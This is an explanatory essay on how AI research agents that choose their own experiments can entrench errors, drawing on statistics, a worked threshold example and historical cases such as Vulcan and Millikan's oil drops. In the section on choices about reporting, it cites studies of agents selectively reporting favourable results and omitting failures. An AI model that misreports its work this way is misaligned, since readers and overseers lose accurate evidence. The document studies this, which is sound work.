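# Epistemic risks when AI research agents choose their own data

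## What it means for a research agent to choose its own data

A research agent is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, chooses and carries out experiments or observations, and draws conclusions with little human direction. The idea is older than today's language models. *Genesis* (2024), a paper on automating biology, describes two earlier "robot scientists" from the same research group: Adam, which investigated the functions of yeast genes, and Eve, which searched for drugs. Newer agents use large language models for parts of the work and operate in chemistry, materials science, optics and machine learning as well as biology.

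An agent that chooses its experiments also chooses its evidence, which can help it learn much faster. But it usually chooses based on what it already believes, so a mistaken belief can keep it from making the observations that would correct that belief. The open questions are whether this happens in practice, how badly, and whether the errors reach the scientific literature.

### The research loop

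*Genesis* defines a robot scientist as a system that forms hypotheses to explain observations, devises experiments to test them, runs the experiments with laboratory robots, uses the results to update the hypotheses' probabilities, and then repeats the cycle.

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example, a system in a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. A pattern-mining program searched a database of about 60,000 recorded facts about baker's yeast for rules about the traits of yeast strains. A linear regression then related those rules to measured levels of amino acids in the cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, one of which was that cells with less arginine resist caffeine better. For each amino acid it investigated, the system selected the hypothesis with the highest weight. Language-model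 agents then designed an experiment, and robots grew the cells and measured their growth and chemistry.

In one case, a result shaped the next hypothesis. The system had predicted that glutamate would make cells more vulnerable to formic acid, but in the experiment it had the opposite effect. A new regression on the data ranked the chemicals in the cells by how well they predicted growth under formic acid. The system based its next hypothesis on aminoadipate, the highest-ranked compound the laboratory had available. The robots tested aminoadipate, and it partly rescued the cells.

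People still prepared stock solutions, carried some plates between machines, checked proposed experiments for safety and set the scope of the system. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, robots make and test new materials overnight, and each result feeds the next experiment, but *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that people set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the full loop from hypothesis to revised hypothesis "still often anecdotal". "Little human direction" is therefore a matter of degree, so it helps to ask which choices people have handed over.

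### The choices an agent can make

The agent's most obvious choice is where to look within its design space, the set of all experiments or observations available to it. In the yeast laboratory, the design space covered the combinations of nutrients and stressors that the robots could handle. To choose the next experiment, an agent needs an acquisition function, a rule that scores the possible experiments. The yeast system used the regression weight for this. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) describes the standard version in materials research, in which the score rises with both the result a statistical model predicts and the model's uncertainty about that prediction. The laboratory runs the top-scoring experiment, refits the model and scores everything again.

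A language-model agent may have no such formula, but its instructions can have a similar effect. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tries one change at a time to a machine-learning model and compares each result with the current best. The paper acknowledges that this design imposes "greedy hill-climbing", in which the agent keeps only changes that improve on the current best.

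Agents can also choose what to repeat. Wakabayashi and Otsuka point out that an optimiser sometimes proposes a condition it has already tested, which helps to measure noise or confirm a result that appears to be the best. The people running the laboratory can forbid repeats if they want to test only new conditions. An agent that repeats only its disappointing results will not check whether its good results were due to chance.

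In the standard loop, the agent stops when its results no longer improve or when they meet a preset criterion. Both rules depend on what the agent has found so far, not on how much of the design space it has left untouched.

Deciding which results to keep matters as much as the agent's other choices about data. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent in a chemistry laboratory chose measurements within limits set by people and flagged failed experiments. Organic chemists confirmed its judgements there. In general, though, a true but unexpected result can look like a failed experiment, and an agent that discards it loses evidence against its own hypothesis. The yeast system kept every outcome in a database, including the refuted hypotheses.

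The last choice is what to report, and the evidence so far on how agents make it is mixed. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), leading agents that write and run statistical analyses refused to pick out favourable results in one setting but picked them out in up to 100% of their analyses in another. In the two case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the agents began with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. Some collaborators thought the agents had settled on these results too early.

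A few systems also change how they make observations. The optics agents in *Goal-Driven Autonomous Optical Experimentation via a Self-Recursive Hardware-Software Harness* (2026) can respond to a result by running a different test, revising the measurement protocol, or changing the method of analysis.

### What the conclusion is about, and what the agent can imagine

Whether the chosen data are good enough depends on their intended use. The target distribution is the range of cases to which the conclusion is meant to apply, along with how often each occurs. Testing a battery only at room temperature does not represent the target distribution if people will use it through northern winters. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that an acquisition function should take this distribution into account. Otherwise the agent may use its tests to reduce uncertainty about cases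 that never come up.

The model class is the set of explanations an agent can consider. The yeast system could consider only linear links between a rule and an amino acid level. A language model has no such explicit limit, but in practice its range can be narrow. When *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) asked language models without extra machinery to work out the rate laws of simulated enzyme reactions, the models tended to fall back on generic textbook formulas.

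Misspecification means that the truth lies outside the model class. No amount of data will then lead the agent to the right explanation, because that explanation is not among its candidates. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, remark that in most modelling the assumption that the class contains the truth "is not credible". Scientists simplify their models on purpose, and sometimes they are mistaken.

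### Ten tests instead of a thousand

A small example shows why someone might let an agent choose its own data. Suppose a material works above an unknown threshold setting between 0 and 1 and fails below it. The agent tests the midpoint, 0.5. If the material fails there, the threshold is higher, so the agent next tests the middle of the upper half. Each test halves the interval that could contain the threshold. If the threshold is 0.62, ten tests go as follows, with settings rounded to four places.

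| Test | Setting | Result | Threshold must lie between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | fails | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | works | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | works | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | fails | 0.5625 and 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | fails | 0.5938 and 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.6094 | fails | 0.6094 and 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.6172 | fails | 0.6172 and 0.625 |
| 8 | 0.6211 | works | 0.6172 and 0.6211 |
| 9 | 0.6191 | fails | 0.6191 and 0.6211 |
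| 10 | 0.6201 | works | 0.6191 and 0.6201 |

The remaining interval is 1/1024 wide. It would take about a thousand evenly spaced experiments to do as well. The advantage grows with the precision required. In *Two faces of active learning*, a survey of machine learning in which the learner chooses its data, Dasgupta notes that about 20 halvings replace a million random examples.

Real problems are rarely this tidy, and the reduction in experiments is usually smaller. The agent that Kabra and colleagues built proposes several hypotheses and runs experiments on which their predictions differ. In simulated laboratories, it needed between a half and a fifth as many experiments as the strongest competing methods, which is still a large reduction if each experiment takes a day.

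The agent is fast because it assumes that a failure at 0.5 means every lower setting would fail too, which lets it rule out half the range with one test.

### The hidden band

If the threshold is still 0.62 but the material also works between 0.10 and 0.15, every row of the table stays the same, because the agent never tests below 0.5 after its first test, at 0.5, fails. It reports that the material works above 0.62 and fails everywhere else, and it gives the threshold to three decimal places. This law is wrong for 5% of the design space and misses more than a tenth of the settings at which the material works.

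The agent never goes back because of its acquisition function. A common choice is expected information gain, which scores an experiment by how much it should reduce uncertainty if the model class is right. If every threshold is equally likely at the start, a test at 0.5 scores one bit, the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question, and a test at 0.12 scores about half a bit. After the failure at 0.5, a test at 0.12 scores zero, because it would fail under every remaining threshold. The most revealing experiment in the design space now has the lowest possible score. Each further halving narrows the estimate of the threshold, which makes the result look better but doesn't correct the error.

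The order of the tests also matters. If the agent had started at 0.12, the material would have worked, and the agent would have converged on a "threshold" at 0.10. It would then have concluded that the material works at every higher setting, when in fact it fails between 0.15 and 0.62.

Checking the conclusion against the same data does not help. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's data may be biased toward the regions it selected, and they guard against this by refitting each hypothesis to random resamples of the data. This is a sensible check for fragile conclusions, but any resample of the ten tests above contains only settings of 0.5 or higher and will still fit a threshold.

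One might instead enlarge the model class to include bands as well as thresholds. This removes the misspecification but gives up much of the speed. The line has room for twenty separate bands of width 0.05, and a failed test in one gives no information about the other nineteen. Dasgupta proves in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that choosing tests cleverly gives essentially no advantage in finding the right one among narrow intervals like these. Twenty evenly spaced tests would be certain to hit the band, but on their own they would locate the threshold only to within 0.05. Ten halvings followed by those twenty tests would hit the band and locate the threshold more precisely, in thirty experiments instead of a thousand. However, someone has to guess how narrow a band is worth looking for.

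The agent in this example finds the best threshold available, but an agent can also settle on a worse one. Dasgupta describes a learner that has to draw a boundary through four groups of points on a line, with 90% of the points in the two outer groups. Its first random sample comes from the outer groups, so it places the boundary between them, in one of the small middle groups, and every later query falls there. It never examines the other small group. It settles on a rule with 5% error when another boundary would have given 2.5%, and even infinitely many queries would not change that. Such lasting error from unrepresentative, self-chosen data is called active learning bias. Sloman and colleagues note that it does not always occur in practice.

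### Three different harms

The hidden band makes it possible to separate harms that are easy to run together.

One harm is a wrong belief, and how much it matters depends on the aim. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), self-driving laboratories may try to optimise a result or to learn a model of how conditions affect outcomes. Missing the band may do no harm if the aim is to find one working material, but if the aim is to find a law, the law will be false. Guided choice is not the only way to make this mistake, since ten tests at random settings would also miss the band about 60% of the time.

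A worse problem is entrenchment, in which an error steers data collection away from the data that would expose it. A hundred tests by halving would miss the band every time, whereas a hundred random tests would miss it in about six runs out of a thousand.

Entrenchment resembles confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for what one already believes or to interpret evidence as supporting it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study of language models, distinguishes bias in how a model selects evidence from bias in how it interprets evidence. In the threshold example, only the selection is biased. The agent has no stake in the answer and interprets all ten results correctly, so reading them more carefully would not have helped.

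The remaining harm is a skewed public record, which can occur with or without the other two. If the agent publishes only the law and its precision, without the ten tests, readers can't see that none of the tests lies below 0.5, and the next agent to consult the literature may treat the lower half of the line as settled. Even an agent with a correct belief can distort the record by leaving out its failures, and reviewers may not notice. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave data-analysis agents different personas, which led them to explore different analyses, and many of the final reports passed methodological review. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) warns that thousands of such outputs, each plausible on its own, could together make the literature less reliable than it looks, though it does not claim that current systems have already caused all of the failures it describes.

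The threshold example proves that a sensible rule can entrench an error, but not how often real agents entrench errors or how often anyone catches them. The following sections review, in turn, evidence from historical cases, statistical theory, simulations, controlled tests of language models, autonomous laboratories and the published literature.

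## Historical cases of observation guided by theory

Scientists used theories to decide what to observe long before machines did, and in some old cases historians know both what the observers believed and what turned out to be true. Some observers made discoveries this way. Others saw things that did not exist, or stopped looking for mistakes too soon. These errors ended in different ways, and a remedy that worked for one would often have failed for another.

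### Seeing and looking

An observation is theory-laden if it depends on what the observer already believes. *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, by Bokulich and Bocchi, explains an early version of this idea, which the French physicist Pierre Duhem gave in 1906. In his account, a physicist works with two instruments at once, the real one on the bench and a simplified one that exists only in theory. Correcting a measurement means replacing the simplified instrument with a better one when it proves too crude, then recalculating the result. Corrections can be large. In the 1920s Raymond Birge, a physicist at Berkeley who compiled the best values of physical constants, reworked a 1907 measurement of the speed of light and moved it from 299,710 to 299,790 kilometres per second. Today's value is 299,792.458, so in this case theory greatly improved the data.

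Philosophers Norwood Hanson, in 1958, and Thomas Kuhn, in 1962, went further and argued that theory affects what people see. Kuhn's evidence included an experiment in which psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman briefly showed people trick playing cards, such as a black four of hearts. Participants reported an ordinary red four of hearts and needed repeated exposures before they noticed anything wrong (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Theory and Observation in Science*, 2009).

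Kuhn imagined Galileo and a follower of Aristotle watching the same pendulum. The Aristotelian would have measured the weight of the stone, the height from which it started and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo would have measured the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Even if both had observed accurately and recorded honestly, the Aristotelian's notebook would have lacked the numbers Galileo needed.

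Theory affected what people saw in the playing card case and what they chose to measure in the pendulum case. When a belief distorts what observers see, a colleague can guard against this by hiding from them which result the belief predicts. This doesn't help the Aristotelian, who has read every measurement correctly but has never taken the ones that matter. Psychologists study this kind of choice with Peter Wason's rule-discovery task, in which people mostly try examples that fit their first guess.

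The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses optimism that investigators can correct for both effects. It cites Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier, who disagreed about whether oxygen existed but reported the same water levels when they ran the same test on a gas. But Priestley had taught Lavoisier the test, so they already agreed on what to measure. Galileo and the Aristotelian would have found it hard to reach that agreement.

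### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that the laws were right, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. He published the position in June 1846, but according to Astronomy's *March 11, 1811*, French astronomers showed little interest, so he sent the prediction by letter to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle found Neptune on 23 September, the day the letter arrived, one degree from the predicted place. The search was quick because Galle and an assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, had a new star chart and only had to look for a point of light that was missing from it.

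In England, James Challis had searched that summer using a similar prediction by John Couch Adams. *Legacy and Refinements* recounts that Challis recorded Neptune twice without recognising it, because he had put off the comparison that would have shown one of the "stars" moving. Le Verrier's calculation was also partly wrong, since it put the planet's average distance from the Sun at 36.2 times the Earth's, when the true figure is about 30. The direction it gave happened to be good enough in 1846 for Galle to find the planet. Once the telescope was pointing there, whether a planet was present did not depend on Le Verrier's calculation.

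Mercury also had an unexplained motion. The point where its orbit comes closest to the Sun shifts by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's laws predict (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier proposed the same kind of explanation, one or more unseen bodies inside Mercury's orbit. According to MacTutor, a history of mathematics archive, the success with Neptune made this proposal credible as well. Some astronomers searched old records for spots that might have been a planet crossing the Sun. PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't* says this first search found no persuasive candidates.

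Then a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, reported seeing a small dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him closely, accepted the observation and computed an orbit, and by February 1860 the new planet, Vulcan, was famous. More sightings followed, from both respected and unknown astronomers. But according to a book review on Fourmilab, when professionals around the world watched the Sun on the dates when Vulcan should have crossed it, every planned campaign found nothing. Le Verrier died in 1877, still believing in Vulcan. At the total eclipse of July 1878, most of the observers who searched for the planet saw nothing, but two experienced astronomers, James Craig Watson and Lewis Swift, said they had found it. *Vulcan the famous planet that never existed* describes how newspapers celebrated again. Another astronomer, Christian Peters, argued that Watson had seen two ordinary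 stars.

The two searches used the same reasoning. Le Verrier's model class contained Newton's law of gravity plus any arrangement of unseen matter. That class included the correct explanation for Uranus but not for Mercury, where the law itself needed replacing and no search for planets could have supplied the replacement. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the 43 arcseconds in 1915 without an extra planet. Hanson discussed the two cases together in a 1962 article, listed in Helms's *Planet Vulcan*, whose subtitle refers to them as the zenith and nadir of Newtonian mechanics.

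Even so, this error was less entrenched than the one in the hidden-band example. Le Verrier's theory predicted where and when the planet should be visible, so its absence would count against the theory, and observers looked for it during many eclipses. *From the Editor* (2016), in a journal of the history of astronomy, describes the failure to find the planet as the first step in the overthrow of Newtonian dynamics. The error lasted because a single failure was easy to excuse. The orbit might need adjusting, or the planet might be directly in front of or behind the Sun during the eclipse. Any round sunspot could also revive the idea. When a hypothesis predicts when it can be tested, repeated failures usually become too hard to excuse, though in this case that took decades.

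### The missing prism

In 1903 René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, France, announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays. An observer in a dark room detected them by watching for a faint spark or a glowing screen to brighten slightly. Many physicists who repeated the experiments saw no change. In 1904 Robert Wood, an American expert in optics, visited Blondlot's laboratory to find out why.

Blondlot was using a prism to spread N-rays into a spectrum, with peaks less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. According to *September 1904*, a history column from the American Physical Society (APS), Wood secretly removed the prism in the dark and asked Blondlot to measure again, and Blondlot still reported the same pattern. Wood wrote in a letter to *Nature*, reproduced in Kook Science's *N ray*, that removing the prism did not seem to affect the positions of the peaks. He also asked Blondlot and an assistant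 to use the rays to work out which way the prism was facing. They got it wrong in all three trials and blamed fatigue. In another demonstration, Blondlot's group held a steel file near a person's eyes, which was supposed to make a dim clock easier to read. Wood swapped the file for a piece of wood, which supposedly gave off no N-rays, and according to The Skeptic's *From the archive* the demonstration still succeeded.

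Blondlot also had photographs (MIT Libraries, 2011). Wood objected that the experimenter knew which exposures were supposed to be brighter and could have unintentionally favoured them slightly. The same objection applies to an automated instrument when a person or program that knows the desired answer sets its exposure, focus or integration time.

In the 1920s, James Chadwick used Wood's method in a dispute between two laboratories over whether certain elements gave off particles when bombarded. Hans Pettersson's assistants in Vienna counted faint flashes on a screen from elements for which Ernest Rutherford's group in Cambridge saw none. Chadwick had the assistants count while he secretly switched the apparatus between normal running and a state in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both states, and the two sides agreed to reject the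 data.

These were errors in what people saw, and a blind test exposed each of them in a single visit. Repeating the observations with the same observers would have produced the same errors. However, a blind test would not have exposed the underlying mistake about Vulcan, because an astronomer who reported seeing no planet was seeing correctly.

### Millikan's drops

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by watching tiny oil drops between two metal plates. Each drop fell with the plates switched off and rose when Millikan switched them on. One can calculate a drop's charge from these two speeds. The charge changed whenever the drop picked up an ion from the air. Millikan found that the charges were always whole multiples of one unit. Felix Ehrenhaft in Vienna insisted that smaller charges, "subelectrons", existed as well.

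In his 1913 paper, Millikan gave results for 58 drops and wrote that this "is not a selected group", but all the drops studied over 60 consecutive days. However, the historian Allan Franklin counted 107 drops in Millikan's notebooks for that period. The Online Ethics Center's *The Millikan Case* reports that he presented 140 of 189 observations. Historians have not all counted the same things, but by every count Millikan left out a substantial share of the work. One exclusion is especially hard to defend. On 16 April 1912, Millikan wrote "Publish" beside the data for the second drop, then calculated its charge, found that it disagreed with the others, and wrote "Won't work". The paper neither includes that drop nor explains its absence.

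Historians have argued about Millikan's notebooks since Holton's *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978) drew attention to his prior belief in a single unit of charge. According to APS, David Goodstein concluded that Millikan left out runs because they were incomplete, and considered the accusations of fraud unwarranted. Franklin recalculated the result with the excluded drops put back and found that the charge hardly changed. The selection mainly made the measurement look more precise than it was.

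Millikan also made a second kind of selection, which he disclosed in his paper. He mostly used drops that took between 10 and 40 seconds to fall the measured distance. Wilcox (2016), in *Robert A. Millikan meets the credibility revolution*, explains that large drops fell too fast to time with a stopwatch, while air currents and collisions with molecules jostled the small ones. A strict statistics teacher would object to choosing subjects by a measured outcome. Wilcox calls the choice "closely reasoned and eminently reasonable", but wishes someone knew why the limits were 10 and 40 seconds. I would trust this rule much more than "Won't work" as a reason to exclude a drop.

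The test depends on how fast a drop fell. Readers can see the test, and a drop with an unusual charge could pass it as easily as any other.

The damage was limited because Millikan kept the rejected data and because his calculations would have revealed any charges that were not whole multiples of the unit. Others could check his choices, and the Caltech Archives' *Robert A. Millikan Oil Drop Experiment Notebooks* are now online. His published unit was about 0.6% too low, at 1.592 instead of 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. APS's *August, 1913* attributes this to a wrong value for the viscosity of air. He used that value for every drop, so even a complete table of drops would not have revealed the mistake.

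### Measurements that agreed too well

Shared errors of this kind explain much of the history of speed-of-light measurements. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, describes how Albert Michelson began an ambitious measurement in California in 1929. Francis Pease and Fred Pearson finished it after his death and published the result in 1935, based on almost 3,000 observations. Over the next six years, measurements by another method agreed with theirs, and Birge recommended a value close to theirs. All of these values were wrong by far more than the error Birge gave for his recommended value.

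| Year | Source of the value | Speed of light (km/s) | Difference from today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Michelson | 299,796 ± 4 | +3.5 |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 | −18.5 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 | −21.5 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 | −21.5 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 | −16.5 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommendation | 299,776 ± 4 | −16.5 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 | +0.5 |
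| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | −0.1 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | +0.2 |

Michelson's 1927 value for the speed of light was more accurate than any of the next five in the table. In 1957, Birge noted that eight results from six investigators, using four methods, had agreed with one another about twice as well as their stated errors implied they should. He suggested that a new apparatus always has faults that push its results away from the accepted value, and that the investigator hunts for these faults until the result comes close to that value. "Then he stops!" Birge wrote. Each correction may be sound, but the investigator looks less hard for the faults that remain. This explanation is a conjecture about motives, and the agreement alone cannot prove it.

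Birge had contributed to the problem. The 1935 observations had a sharp central peak and long tails, and Birge estimated the error from the peak alone, treating the tails as bad observations. The spread of all the data was ±13.3, more than twice the accepted ±6. With an error of ±13.3, today's value would have been only mildly surprising.

People who used the speed of light for other work helped to correct its accepted value. During the Second World War, British engineers guiding aircraft by radar found that the official value gave them wrong distances. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy when surveying with American radar. He checked the equipment and the calculations, and only as a last resort calculated the speed that would make the distances fit. Mary Jane Camplair of the Army Map Service had independently analysed the same discrepancy, and her correction implied almost the same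 speed. Physicists now often guard against Birge's stopping problem with blind analysis, in which they finish their corrections before they see the final number.

To find out how common such surprises were, Henrion and Fischhoff, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986, reprinted 2012), compared successive measurements of physical constants and counted how often a new result fell more than 2.3 stated standard deviations from the old one. If the stated errors were right, this should happen about 2% of the time. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, report that it happened in roughly 10 to 40% of cases. W. J. Youden had already complained in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) that the gap between two laboratories was almost always a large multiple of the errors they had calculated.

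The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements in particle physics, describes most of its history plots as a "dull progression" towards greater precision around values consistent with the first ones. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) quotes this and disagrees, pointing to the jumps in the plots. Each view could be right for different constants. Understated errors have many causes, so the 10 to 40% figure does not measure how often expectations misled physicists.

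Understated errors also affect what people choose to measure next. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give a small example. Suppose an unknown quantity *u* is equally likely to lie anywhere between −*s* and *s*. One option pays nothing and the other pays 1 − *u*, so the second is better unless *u* exceeds 1. If *s* is at least 1, learning *u* before choosing is worth

*s*/4 + 1/(4*s*) − 1/2

on average. With *s* = 2 this comes to 0.125. Someone who wrongly believes that *s* = 1 gets zero, and concludes that there is no point in measuring *u* at all. Hammitt and Shlyakhter also construct a case in which overconfidence makes information look more valuable than it is, so the effect does not always run this way. But where it does, an overconfident investigator, human or machine, will skip the measurement that would have corrected the overconfidence.

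### The ozone flags

Software was making some of these choices by the 1980s. Contrary to the best-known story about this, NASA's computers did not discard the implausibly low readings that were evidence of the Antarctic ozone hole.

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. The processing software flagged total ozone below 180 Dobson units, the standard measure of the amount of ozone overhead, as a possible error because nobody had reliably recorded values that low. It did not delete the flagged readings. In 1984 the NASA team noticed a cluster of them over Antarctica from October 1983 and compared them with data from the ground station at the South Pole, which was reporting about 300 units. The ground station's figures were wrong, so a reasonable check against independent data wrongly suggested that the satellite was at fault.

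Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published first, in May 1985. Their measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica went back to the 1950s and showed that average October ozone had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200. NASA's team had been preparing to present its own low values at a conference that summer. The satellite data still existed, so the team could go back to them. In 1986, Richard Stolarski and colleagues confirmed the decline and showed that it covered an area the size of the continent.

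The flag therefore delayed recognition of a real change but did not destroy the evidence for it. Its threshold was based on past experience, which is a sensible way to catch broken instruments but makes real changes in the atmosphere easy to miss. The error was limited by the decision to keep the suspect readings and by a long series of routine measurements that nobody had chosen with an ozone hole in mind.

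### Collider triggers

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, cannot keep its suspect readings because it produces more data than any storage system could hold. Bunches of protons cross inside its detectors up to 40 million times a second, and each crossing has recently produced around 60 collisions. A trigger, a system that selects within moments which crossings to keep, permanently discards nearly all of them.

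At ATLAS, one of the two large general-purpose detectors, the trigger has two stages. In the run that began in 2022, custom electronics processed a coarse summary of each crossing and passed on about 100,000 crossings a second. Software then processed those in more detail and stored roughly 3,000 a second for full analysis, or about one crossing in 13,000. A crossing is usually kept only if it contains something on a list that physicists drew up in advance, such as an energetic electron or muon, or a large imbalance of momentum. The list reflects theories about what new particles would look like. For example, a particle that travelled some distance before decaying could fail the standard conditions, so the experiments have added special triggers for such particles.

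This is an extreme case of observation guided by theory. The Vulcan searchers could look again at the next eclipse, and NASA could reanalyze its archived data, but nobody can re-examine a discarded crossing, so physicists build in some safeguards.

One protection is to keep some crossings at random, which physicists call zero-bias events. Because the chance of keeping each one is known, physicists can use them to study ordinary crossings and to help measure what the other triggers miss. A random check sample can test an agent's conclusions in the same way. But random selection captures few rare events. If a detector keeps 10 random crossings a second and a new process occurs in one crossing in a billion, the process would happen every 25 seconds, but the random sample would catch it only about once in three years of continuous running.

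Anomaly-detection triggers are meant to fill this gap. CMS, the other general-purpose detector, began using them in its first trigger stage in 2024. One of them, AXOL1TL, is a neural network trained on zero-bias events. It learns the usual pattern of particles and energies, scores each new crossing by how far it departs from that pattern, and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so physicists don't have to specify a new particle in advance. However, the network receives only the coarse summary available at that stage and cannot detect anomalies that the summary leaves out. Many unusual crossings will also come from rare but familiar physics or detector faults.

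CMS also stores reduced records of many more crossings than it can keep in full, trading detail for coverage. These measures compensate for one another's weaknesses. Random events are unbiased but too few to catch anything rare. The anomaly triggers can catch rare events, but they depend on what the network has learned to treat as normal. None of these measures can show that the discarded crossings contained nothing new.

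### How often guided observation misleads

Historians and scientists retell cases such as Vulcan and N-rays because they are more striking than the thousands of occasions on which someone looked for what a theory predicted and found roughly that. A list of famous failures cannot show how often theory-guided observation fails, because it leaves out the total number of attempts. Adding famous successes such as Neptune would not help, because the total would still be missing.

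The list also includes only errors that somebody caught, so the most entrenched mistakes are the most likely to be missing. Their absence would make the record look too reassuring, while the preference for dramatic failures makes it look too alarming. There is no obvious way to tell which effect is larger.

Henrion and Fischhoff came closest to measuring how often theory-guided choice of observations misleads, because they followed whole series of measurements instead of picking out memorable ones. But their figure combines every cause of understated error, and it concerns physicists measuring quantities that others would measure again. Isolating the effect of guided choice would require comparing it with another way of choosing observations, on problems where the right answer is known.

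## Choosing experiments with a wrong model

One can calculate how choosing experiments affects an agent's error by fixing the truth in advance and comparing the agent with one that spreads its experiments evenly. The result depends mainly on whether the model class contains the truth. If it does, the agent that chooses its experiments usually learns faster and reaches the same answer. When the class does not contain the truth, that agent can settle on a worse answer than the one that spreads its experiments evenly, and more data chosen in the same way will not correct it.

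### Expected information gain

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed measuring the information in an experiment in 1956. In modern notation, the expected information gain of an experiment ξ is

EIG(ξ) = E[log *p*(*y* | θ, ξ) − log *p*(*y* | ξ)]

Here *y* is the result and θ is the set of unknown quantities in the agent's model. The first probability is the one the agent would assign to the result if it knew θ, and the second is the one it assigns now. E is the average over all the values of θ the agent considers possible and all the results they could produce. The score is high when knowing θ would greatly sharpen the prediction, because the result then carries a lot of information about θ. The score is in bits if the logarithms are base 2.

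Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, list some equivalent definitions, including the expected fall in uncertainty and the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before the experiment. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

In the hidden-band example, the test at 0.12 scored zero because both probabilities of a failure there were 1, which makes both logarithms 0.

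Every probability in the formula comes from the agent's own model, so the formula does not include the process that actually generates the results. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) points out that the agent relies on its model twice, first to choose the data and then to interpret them.

### When the model class contains the truth

It might seem that self-chosen data must always distort the conclusion, but Bayes' rule shows otherwise. After a series of experiments, the agent's belief in each value of θ is proportional to

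*p*(θ) × the product over all experiments of *p*(ξ | past results) × *p*(*y* | θ, ξ)

The middle factor is the probability of choosing that experiment. The agent chooses based on results it already has, so this factor is the same for every θ and cancels. The agent ends up with the same beliefs as if someone else had dictated the same list of experiments. The factor does not cancel if the agent leaves out some of the results that guided its choices.

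Even an agent that reads the data correctly needs experiments that distinguish the true θ from other values. Paninski, in *Design of experiments via information theory*, proved a theorem on the effectiveness of choosing each input for maximum information. Kujala (2015), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, studied agents that look only one experiment ahead. In the long run, and under certain conditions, their choices are D-optimal. When fitting a straight line, a D-optimal design gives the smallest region of joint uncertainty about the intercept and slope. Kujala also credits Paninski with results on consistency, meaning that the estimates converge on the true value.

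These results assume that the class contains a true value. If it does, that value gives the best predictions at every setting, so the agent can test at any of them. Sloman and colleagues illustrate this with data from only part of the range of a curve *y* = *x*². With these data, an agent that assumes *y* = β*x*² and estimates β gets the whole curve right, but one that assumes *y* = β*x* does worse than it would with data from the full range.

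When a model class does not contain the truth, no member of it is best at every setting. *Bayesian asymptotics with misspecified models* (De Blasi and Walker, 2018) gives a condition under which the agent's beliefs concentrate around the members closest to the truth in KL divergence. In an experiment, this closeness is averaged over the settings tested, so which member is closest depends on which settings the agent chooses to test.

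The problem comes more from where the tests are located than from each choice depending on earlier results. Sinha and Wiens, in *Asymptotics for Robust Sequential Designs in Misspecified Regression Models*, conclude that standard inference can safely ignore that dependence when the design is robust, even in moderately sized samples.

### Fitting a line to a parabola

Suppose the truth is *y* = *x*², *x* can take any value from −1 to 1, and the conclusion should hold equally across this range. The agent's model class contains only straight lines, *y* = *a* + *bx*, with random noise of standard deviation σ.

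For a model of this kind, the formula that Sloman and colleagues derive simplifies to

EIG(*x*) = ½ log(1 + *v*(*x*)/σ²)

where *v*(*x*) is the variance that expresses the agent's uncertainty about the height of the line at *x*. The agent tests wherever this uncertainty is greatest. It equals

*v*(*x*) = var(*a*) + 2*x* cov(*a*, *b*) + *x*² var(*b*)

which is a U-shaped function of *x*. A U-shaped function on an interval is always highest at one of the two ends, so every test takes place at −1 or +1.

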